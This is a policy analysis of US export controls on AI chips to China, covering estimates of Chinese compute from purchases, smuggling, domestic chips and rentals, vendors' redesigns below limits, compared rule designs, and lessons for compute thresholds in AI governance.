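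Rented chips are the least certain part of China's computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. American cloud companies hold about 16 million, and outsiders don't know who rents the chips that American AI labs don't use.

Estimates of the American lead in computing power depend on what they count. ChinaTalk's total implies a lead of about six to one if Americans can use everything that Chinese companies don't. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also puts the ratio at about six in its December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial*, which compares chips installed in the United States with all those available to Chinese firms. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine.

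The gap in data center power is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and forecasts 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. These figures include data centers for ordinary computing, and earlier estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. Still, the United States leads by 2.3 to one in power and by at least six to one in AI computing, which suggests that China is shorter of good chips than of data centers to put them in.

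The American lead in computing power is wider at the largest single sites than it is nationally. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The size of single sites matters because training works best on chips in one place. It now looks doubtful that China could match the largest American training runs with less total computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* had argued that it could, which was plausible when the largest American cluster had about 100,000 chips.

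### Prices and rents

The 50 percent markup on B200 servers in July 2025 is evidence of a shortage, since Chinese buyers who pay more than Americans for the same chip would buy more at the American price. The shortage seems to have worsened since. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million on the black market, though racks hold different numbers of chips, so this doesn't directly give a price per chip. Downing also reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners abroad to keep 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, which would have pushed some Chinese companies back toward smugglers.

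A black-market price also compensates the smuggler for risk, though, and it applies only to the few chips sold this way. Rents are better evidence in this respect because ordinary companies pay them for lawful chips too. At times, rents have suggested less scarcity than black-market prices do. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that a server with eight H100s rented in China for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000. That is about $1.80 per chip per hour, no more than Americans were paying. Many new Chinese data centers stood partly empty because local governments and inexperienced investors had built them in the wrong places or with the wrong equipment.

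H100s were idle in China while DeepSeek and others were short of chips. A national total counts idle chips in remote provinces the same as chips in large training clusters, so it overstates the computing power developers can use.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese executives often complain about chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The complaints became more specific after the November 2026 rule on renting. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its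 long-term target for data centers.

These statements are useful because executives of listed companies can get into trouble for misleading investors. But American developers complain about shortages too, and a company that expects to miss a target has a reason to blame the export controls instead of its own decisions. None of the statements includes a figure for how many chips a company lacks.

DeepSeek's remark also doesn't apply to everyone. Chinese startups lack money as well as chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without controls, Alibaba would have bought far fewer chips than Microsoft.

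### The lag between models

Another approach is to compare models instead of chips. Freedom Frequency puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lead could reach nine months because of the controls and American measures against distillation. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

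To compare a lag with a shortage of chips, one has to convert months into computing power. Epoch has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. At 4.5 times, seven months correspond to

4.5<sup>7/12</sup> ≈ 2.4

The best Chinese models are therefore about as good as those a developer with 2.4 times less computing power would have. The national gap in computing power is at least six to one, and at the same growth rate a gap of seven to one would mean a lag of about 15 months. Chinese developers do better than expected given their chips, probably because they learn from published American methods, train on the outputs of American models, and concentrate their chips on fewer projects.

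This makes the lag a poor measure of the controls. It could stay at seven months while the gap in chips doubled, or shrink because of a clever idea unrelated to chips. It also covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. Besides limiting the best model a country can train, a shortage of chips limits how many people can use the model and how many experiments researchers can run.

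### A worked total for 2025

The next table estimates how much computing power reached Chinese companies through each channel in 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Channel | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 60,000 | 75,000 | 270,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 190,000 | 480,000 | 1,290,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 380,000 | 590,000 | 830,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 360,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,800,000 |
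| **Total** | **1.0 million** | **2.2 million** | **4.2 million** |

The assumptions are as follows.

- **Legal purchases.** The low value counts only the 380,000 or so H20s that Nvidia sold between late January and April 9. ChinaTalk has Nvidia selling almost 1.5 million H20s in all, and analysts think about a million of those were sold in 2024, which leaves 500,000 for the central value. The high value adds another 20,000 H20s for early January, up to 10,000 H100 equivalents for AMD's chips, and 1.5 million smaller Nvidia cards. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If Nvidia had 55 percent of the market, as an analyst told Kok and colleagues, it must have delivered about 2 million. The H20 accounts for only a quarter of them. The high value treats the rest as L20s, worth 0.12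 of an H100 each.
- **Smuggled chips.** All three values are Epoch's estimates for 2025.
- **Chinese-made chips.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips. The low value treats them all as 910Bs (0.34 of an H100), the high value treats them all as 910Cs (0.77), and the central value splits them evenly. The other 850,000 Chinese chips count as 0.13, 0.17 or 0.26 each. These are ChinaTalk's figures for Baidu's chips, for the average of the smaller makers and for Cambricon's chips.
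- **Chips rented abroad.** The central and high values come from ChinaTalk. The Institute for Progress, which Kok and colleagues cite, projected about 1 million for the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If capacity also grew 2.8 times in 2026, it was only 360,000 at the end of 2025, which is the low value.

The first three rows count chips that arrived during the year. The last row counts all the chips Chinese companies were renting around the end of the year, including those from contracts they had signed earlier, so it somewhat overstates how much renting grew. The real total is unlikely to be as low as the sum of the low values or as high as the sum of the high ones, since the four estimates are probably not all too high or all too low.

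Renting was the largest channel in the central estimate, at almost half of the total, but it has the least evidence behind it. In the low estimate, Chinese-made chips slightly exceed it. The BIS rule of November 2026 thus targeted probably the largest source. Legal purchases, the subject of most of the political debate, made up 3 percent. They count for more when chips are compared by memory speed, because the 500,000 H20s in the central estimate then equal about 600,000 H100s.

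American-designed chips made up nearly three quarters of the central total. Part of the rest also depended on foreign manufacturing, because many of Huawei's chips contained dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that all the chips from those dies are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. That is higher than estimates of the number of dies suggest, but even a lower figure would exceed what SMIC made for Huawei in the same period.

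The estimate of the smuggled share may be too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all Blackwell chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts with its share of the system and counting as 2.5 H100s, the total would be 1.9 million H100 equivalents. If they were all H100s drawing about 1.4 kilowatts each, it would be 1.1 million. Both totals are well above Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, though *No Red Flags* also covers most of 2026.

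Their public evidence is trade data. China reports importing servers worth 75 times as much from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers. Stronger evidence comes from the prices of servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia, which average $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is far too much for an ordinary server and about right for one with eight advanced AI chips.

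### From the total to the shortfall

None of this yet gives the difference the controls have made. One cautious way to estimate it is to ask what Chinese buyers could have bought with the money they actually spent. According to Epoch, they paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the combined arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. At roughly $30,000 per H100, the same money would have bought 600,000. For smuggled chips they paid about 50 percent over the American price, so the money behind Epoch's 660,000 would have bought another 330,000 in a legal market. Together, the loss is

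380,000 + 330,000 ≈ 0.7 million H100 equivalents

The true loss is probably larger, because companies would have spent more if better chips had been on sale.

The other way is to assume that Chinese demand would have kept pace with everyone else's. In 2023, 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue came from sales of the newly restricted products to China and the other affected countries. The same share of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents would be 4 to 5 million, which is 1.2 to 2.2 million more than ChinaTalk's total. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those sales went to other countries and American spending has since grown so fast that Chinese companies could hardly have kept up.

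At the end of 2025, Chinese developers probably had between 0.7 and 2.2 million fewer H100 equivalents than they would have had without the chip controls, a reduction of between a fifth and a little under half. The range doesn't include the effects of the controls on Huawei and on chipmaking equipment. If TSMC could still make Huawei's chips openly, or if SMIC had EUV machines, China's own production would be much larger.

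The difference has probably grown since. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licenses, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. By this estimate, Chinese companies get about half of their computing power through channels that Washington could still close.

### Do American sales slow down Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warns that controls encourage Chinese alternatives that could compete with Nvidia, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). On this view, selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips and deprives Huawei of customers. His opponents reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips anyway and that every chip Nvidia sells there adds to China's computing power immediately.

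| | If sales keep China dependent | If China seeks self-sufficiency anyway | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support for chipmaking | Takes off after the controls | Starts before them | Started in 2014, grew after 2022 |
| Beijing's response when Washington allows sales | Lets companies buy | Restricts purchases | Discouraged the H20, rationed the H200 |
| Chinese chip output after a ban | Rises with demand | Limited by machines and memory | Rising, but buyers wait over a year |
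| Chinese developers' choice of chips for training | Switch when Nvidia's are banned | Keep using Nvidia's where they can | Mostly still Nvidia |

The evidence in the first row partly supports both sides. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and raised another 204 billion in 2019, three years before the first AI chip rule. In 2024 it raised 344 billion, as much as in the first two rounds together. China's chip ambitions therefore predate the controls, but the controls probably made Beijing willing to spend more on them. Cao's *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (2026) describes large Chinese technology companies turning to custom chips instead of the general-purpose kind that Nvidia dominates. Analysts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest rules to add to the incentive.

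The second row counts against Huang's argument. Beijing also saw that sales could create dependence, and it restricted purchases of both chips after Washington allowed them. The United States therefore can't keep China dependent simply by offering to sell.

More demand also does little for Chinese chipmakers while they can't meet existing demand. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, and companies such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. High-bandwidth memory limits production further. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese-made memory of this kind, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. These limits come largely from the controls on equipment and memory, which do slow Chinese chipmaking. Huang's argument applies only to the controls on finished chips.

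In the short run, American sales add to Chinese supply almost one for one. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 chips to have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit would add nearly a quarter to that. The sale would leave China with less computing power only if it reduced Huawei's sales by more than that amount, which is very unlikely while customers are waiting for Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress argues that with enough H200s, Chinese labs could build supercomputers about as fast as the best American ones, at a roughly 50 percent higher cost.

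Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find the errors in its software, and their money pays for new factories. It is too early to see the full effect, but Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 allow a rough test. Each figure is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
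|---|---|---|
| Looser, with renting through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right, loose controls keep Chinese chipmaking weak and strict ones make it strong. The ratio in 2030 is then five to one under either policy, but strict controls make it higher in the years before. If he is wrong and Chinese chipmaking grows equally fast either way, strict controls leave China with much less computing power. On these numbers, his argument justifies looser controls only for someone who cares mainly about the years after 2030 or about American companies' revenue. But the scenarios are guesses about the future of two industries, and slightly faster Chinese expansion under strict controls would change the result.

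### What the controls cost American companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, bank loans and employment also declined. They cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the report finds no evidence that they replaced them with new customers in the United States or friendly countries.

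The study covers controls on named Chinese companies in many industries, mostly from before the AI boom, so its results don't transfer directly to Nvidia. A supplier of ordinary components that loses a Chinese customer may struggle to replace it. Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill, so when it can't send a Blackwell chip to China, it can usually sell it elsewhere. Its clearest losses came from the H20s it was left with in 2025, which few customers outside China wanted.

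If Chinese customers bought 20 percent of Nvidia's output today, they would be spending well over $20 billion a quarter, about ten times what Nvidia earned from its licensed sales in China in the quarter to October 2026. As long as Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, most of that isn't lost revenue. It would become a loss if American demand slowed, and by then many of the Chinese customers might be buying from Huawei.

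The makers of chipmaking equipment have less protection from lost sales in China. China is one of their largest markets, and there is no comparable shortage of machines elsewhere that would let them sell the same equipment to other buyers. Their machines are also the products China most needs to make its own AI chips.

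## Why the cycle repeats and which rule designs could slow it

A vendor that loses Chinese customers because of a new rule can win some of them back with a chip just below the limit, since BIS publishes both the limit and the formula for calculating it. The vendor knows that BIS may restrict the new chip later and must decide whether designing it still makes business sense. A simple model shows how officials could change that decision.

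### When a redesign pays

A redesign pays when

monthly profit × months until the next rule > design cost + expected loss on unsold stock

The expected loss is the chance that a ban comes too suddenly for the vendor to sell its stock, multiplied by what it would then lose. Monthly profit should include only the amount above what the vendor could have earned by using the same factory capacity to make other chips.

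Suppose a chip for China earns $100 million a month and costs $200 million to design, and the vendor sees a 50 percent chance of being left with $800 million of worthless stock. The design cost plus the expected loss on stock is $600 million, so the redesign pays if the next rule is more than six months away. The table varies these assumptions, with dollar amounts in millions. All the figures are invented.

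| Case | Months on sale | Profit | Design cost | Expected stock loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 1,200 | 200 | 400 | +600 |
| Earlier rule | 4 | 400 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Three times as much stock at risk | 12 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,200 | −200 |
| Earlier rule, cheap redesign, little stock | 4 | 400 | 10 | 40 | +350 |

Redesigning a chip to comply with export controls can become a bad investment if the next rule comes sooner or the risk of unsold stock grows. But a quicker rule does little to deter a redesign that costs almost nothing, and the A800 cost close to that. Allen told Congress that Nvidia made it by blowing fuses on A100s to slow their links. A vendor could do this after receiving an order, so it would need little separate stock.

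Buyers can also undo the effect of imposing a rule earlier. If they expect the rule and place a year's orders in four months, monthly profit triples and the vendor still earns $1,200 million. But the vendor needs enough factory capacity to fill those orders, which Nvidia evidently lacked in early 2025.

By a rough estimate, the H20 redesign was well worth doing for Nvidia, even though a sudden ban came after 14 months. The chip brought in close to $17 billion before the license requirement of April 2025. If half of that was profit, Nvidia earned about $8.5 billion, nearly twice its later $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

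This calculation overstates Nvidia's extra profit if the company could have sold other chips instead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in spring 2025 that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, so every H20 displaced a chip for another customer. In that case the extra profit was small, and Nvidia's interest in China had more to do with future sales. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* reports that Jensen Huang has stressed that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips are likely to buy more of them, and the calculation leaves out those later sales.

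### Bunching below a threshold

Economists call this behavior bunching and have studied it mostly in small companies. Many French labor rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees. The French research institute IPP (2022) describes a spike in the number of companies with 49 employees, followed by a trough from 50 upward. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used such distortions to estimate that the cost of the rules is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

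Forty-nine is 2 percent below 50. The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below the nearest limit, and the RTX 4090D's is 1.9 percent below.

When a rule imposes many obligations at the fiftieth employee, a company that would otherwise have 52 employees may stay at 49, while one that would otherwise have 500 accepts the obligations and grows. Under a presumption of denial, chip vendors could not accept extra obligations in exchange for selling a faster chip, so Nvidia cut even the H100, which had more than six times the permitted total processing performance (TPP), down to the limit. The 2023 notification tier was less strict, but Nvidia kept the H20 below that too.

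French companies can also stay below 50 employees by splitting in two or underreporting their staff. These tricks resemble splitting a rental contract among several data centers and mislabeling chips. But a labor ministry can tolerate many 49-person companies, whereas BIS has treated the best chip below its limit as a reason to change the limit. BIS could avoid some of these changes by considering, before it publishes a limit, whether it would accept the best chip the limit allows.

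### Why regulators fall behind

The delay was only partly due to ignorance. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022 the government knew its policy would not work as intended while the A800 and H800 remained on sale. BIS restricted both chips ten months later. If BIS had acted in January 2023, the A800 would have been on sale for about two months instead of 11.

BIS needs outside help with technical facts because its small staff can't follow every product. Companies have those facts but also an interest in the outcome. This problem is much older than AI chips. Between 1993 and early 2002, presidents revised the limit above which computers needed an export license seven times, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The last increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. To justify it, the government named ten companies that would soon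 sell computers at the new limit, but GAO found that only one made such a machine. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found the government's reasons for a later change incomplete.

Officials can also make mistakes when they don't consult the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, complained that BIS had written the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry. It warned that the same silicon would count against national caps several times as it crossed borders, first as a wafer, then as a die and then as a packaged chip. This flaw seems real, even though lobbyists have every reason to look for faults in a rule.

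Vendors also have reason to doubt that a restriction will last. Brookings describes "seesawing" decisions on the H20, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the security think tank IST, finds that the changes of January 2026 sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. In the model, a chance of reversal lowers the expected loss on unsold stock, because the vendor can keep the chips and wait, and it makes lobbying a better investment. Trade talks add to the doubt. The Hill reported that Lutnick linked the H20's return to rare earths. It also isn't clear which department a vendor should watch. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan said of the November 2026 rule, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

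Allies have their own industries to protect, and Washington has not always consulted them. The United States raised its computer limit in 2002 without the consensus of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated such controls. State Department officials told GAO that this could make later agreements harder to reach. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Harithas and Schumacher, warns that tariffs could also alienate the governments whose help the chip controls need.

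### The rule designs compared

The next table compares six ways to write a control. BIS has used most of them, often together.

| Design | What it closes | What it opens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Sales of faster chips | Chips just below the limit, clusters of slower chips | Cheap to run, but soon out of date |
| Limit updated on a schedule | Long delays before a correction | Disputes over what to measure against, rushes before any tightening | Regular technical assessments |
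| Broad control with exceptions | New chips and routes by default | Early and oversized license applications | Paperwork, conflict with allies |
| Letter to one company | One company's chip, within days | Competitors' chips, lobbying for a reversal | Unsold stock, unpredictable rules |
| Control of use and customer | Renting and changes of tenant | Hidden customers, split contracts | Checks on every large customer |
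| Joint rules with allies | Replacement by foreign suppliers | Gaps where governments disagree | Slow negotiation, concessions |

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta et al., 2024) calls limits on chip performance a "deeply flawed" game of whack-a-mole. One long-standing flaw is that a limit on a single machine does little to limit what many machines can do together. In 2000, exporters needed a license to send computers above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China. People were already linking unrestricted computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). An advisory committee looked at three other measures of speed, but none solved the problem. SemiAnalysis describes the same gap in the limits on AI chips. BIS's performance density limit narrowed that gap but did not close it.

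A scheduled update needs a reference point, and the two main proposals choose opposite ones. Triolo wants the limit to follow the industry's most advanced chips, and suggests defining "cutting edge" as Nvidia's Rubin chips or their successors. The Semiconductor Industry Association reports that the total processing performance (TPP) of some members' chips has nearly quadrupled in two years. If that pace continued and the limit stayed two years behind such chips, China could buy chips with about a quarter of their TPP, and the limit would rise about fourfold every two years.

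In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), John Moolenaar instead proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let vendors sell chips only marginally better than the best ones China can make in commercial quantities. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year. Vendors could still design chips to fit the limit, probably with more confidence because they would know when it would next change, but each chip would add little to what Chinese buyers could get at home.

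In 2025 this limit would have been loose, because Huawei's 910C, which Moolenaar names as China's leading chip, has more than five times the H20's TPP. He would therefore also cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." By ChinaTalk's estimates, China's own chips and legal imports came to about 8 percent at the end of 2025, or about 16 percent with smuggled and rented chips. Both figures treat all non-Chinese computing power as American, which lowers China's share. Whether the cap left any room for sales would depend on whether officials counted smuggled and rented chips, which they can't see.

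Broad controls avoid some of these calculations by requiring a license unless an exception applies. BIS said the exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule would keep trade moving with destinations that raise no security concerns. But national caps give companies a reason to stockpile licenses. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected applicants to file early and request more than they needed, partly to block competitors, and warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allowance. India and Luxembourg would have had the same cap despite their difference in size.

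A letter to one company works fastest, and it can also fix a weakness in controls based on how chips will be used. BIS's supercomputer control depends on what the seller knows about that use. IFP argued that the H20 orders in early 2025 were large enough to reveal the buyers' plans. It estimated that the buyers could have avoided building restricted supercomputers only by spreading 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centers. IFP suggested either an "is informed" letter or a milder "red flag" letter. A red flag letter would not in itself have stopped the shipments, but Nvidia could no longer have claimed that it had no reason to suspect a restricted use. The government chose the "is informed" letter.

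A drawback of unpublished limits is that other vendors may not learn them. Triolo complains that BIS never published the criteria it applied to the H20's successors. Secrecy could in principle stop a vendor from designing to the limit, but Nvidia seems to have known one unpublished limit, on memory speed, because its 6000D reportedly came within 0.2 percent of it.

Controls on use target what officials care about, but they need boundaries too. Harithas and Schumacher write that SMIC once connected an advanced factory to one for older chips with a bridge that carried wafers on an automated track. On paper there were two factories, and only one was restricted. BIS responded in December 2024 by treating a building's physical connection to an advanced factory as a warning sign. Two years later it had to define "linked data centers" for similar reasons.

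The legal basis for controlling rented chips is also unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the success of cloud controls to depend on their scope, technically sound enforcement, and what it means to treat a service as an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds the definition of cloud infrastructure in the Senate version of the bill too narrow. Providers outside that definition would be an obvious option for Chinese customers.

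Only joint rules stop a Japanese or Dutch company from replacing an American supplier. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how the United States secured such rules by granting exemptions. Joint rules suit chipmaking equipment, which changes slowly and comes from a few countries. Almost every leading AI chip vendor is American, so waiting for other governments to agree on chip rules would mostly give buyers more time.

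### Narrower or wider controls

Triolo, who works for a consulting firm, makes the most detailed case for narrower controls. He argues that officials have never shown what the controls achieve, and that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rule. Some of the rule's limits were out of date from the start, since it treated 16- and 14-nanometer logic chips as advanced when the leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometer ones. Every Chinese factory that loses access to foreign machines also becomes a place to test Chinese ones. He would lift the controls on memory, update the others regularly with advice from a standing industry panel, and stop spending inspectors' time on old chips such as the A100.

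The point about inspectors is strong, because an agency with a dozen officers abroad can't check everything. His claim that the benefits are unclear is weaker, since the controls have probably reduced Chinese developers' computing power by between a fifth and almost half. A limit also doesn't have to keep up with the industry's most advanced technology if older technology is good enough for a weapon. An industry panel would have the same conflict of interest that GAO found in 2002.

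Others worry more about markets outside China. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that caps on chip exports to 120 countries, including Israel and India, would isolate American companies and let Chinese competitors into those markets. That objection applies much less to a ban on sales to China than to broad controls on third countries.

IFP makes the best case for wider and faster controls. It blames delay for the worst failures, such as the H800 sales and Huawei's memory stockpile. It proposes that BIS update its limits regularly and that the government set up a technical team, ideally at the AI Safety Institute, to forecast which chips will matter. Such a team might have noticed earlier that running models was becoming as important as training them. IFP says AI researchers could see this almost a year before its article appeared.

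McGuire adds that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, so the government doesn't need to relax the rules to compete with it. Advocates of relaxation have called each newly permitted chip outdated, according to a reply to them published by the Asia Society. This is a problem for a limit that follows the frontier, because there will always be a chip one generation old.

The case for wider controls depends on forecasts, and BIS has a poor forecasting record. It focused on the speed of links between chips in 2022 and on arithmetic performance in 2023, and both times it missed something important. A wider rule reduces the damage from a bad forecast, but it also covers more harmless products, as happened with television chips in November 2026.

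One side would end the redesign cycle with wider and faster controls, which shorten the time a redesigned chip can be sold and raise the risk of unsold stock until redesigning is no longer profitable. The other would narrow the controls so that vendors can sell their ordinary chips and have no need to redesign them. The January 2026 rule took the second approach for the H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Narrower controls can therefore reduce redesigns while giving China much more computing power.

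### Lessons for compute governance

Some proposals for AI safety would rely on the same kind of limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests attaching secure devices to AI chips to help verify and enforce international rules. Governments would first have to agree on which chips to cover, and the paper takes entry 3A090 as evidence that they can. It argues that after October 2023 the entry's definition covered the relevant chips and that smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That is too favorable, since the H20 was a legal workaround, but the definition did cover the most powerful training chips without covering ordinary computers.

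AI safety rules often set a threshold for a different number, the total operations used to train a model. Above it, a developer must report to the government or take precautions. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), call such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A developer can stay below one by training on the outputs of a stronger model, or make a model more capable after training by letting it compute longer on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could fine-tune a model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, using 1 percent more, and the total of 9.09 × 10<sup>25</sup> would still be below the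 threshold, regardless of what the model had learned to do.

Better algorithms make the threshold less effective even if nobody tries to evade it. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in the same paper, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Frequent updates would help, but as with chips, someone has to notice the change and act on it.

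According to the paper on hardware guarantees, developers with more computing power will very likely stay ahead anyway. But their lead doesn't stop others from reaching a particular capability, as DeepSeek did with V3.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar distinction to the export controls. It argues that they have worked reasonably well at holding back China's AI industry as a whole, which needs large-scale computing power, but that if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, they are unlikely to stop an adversary from using it. The paper also warns of path dependency, since Washington's choice to govern AI by denying chips to China shaped the policies that followed.
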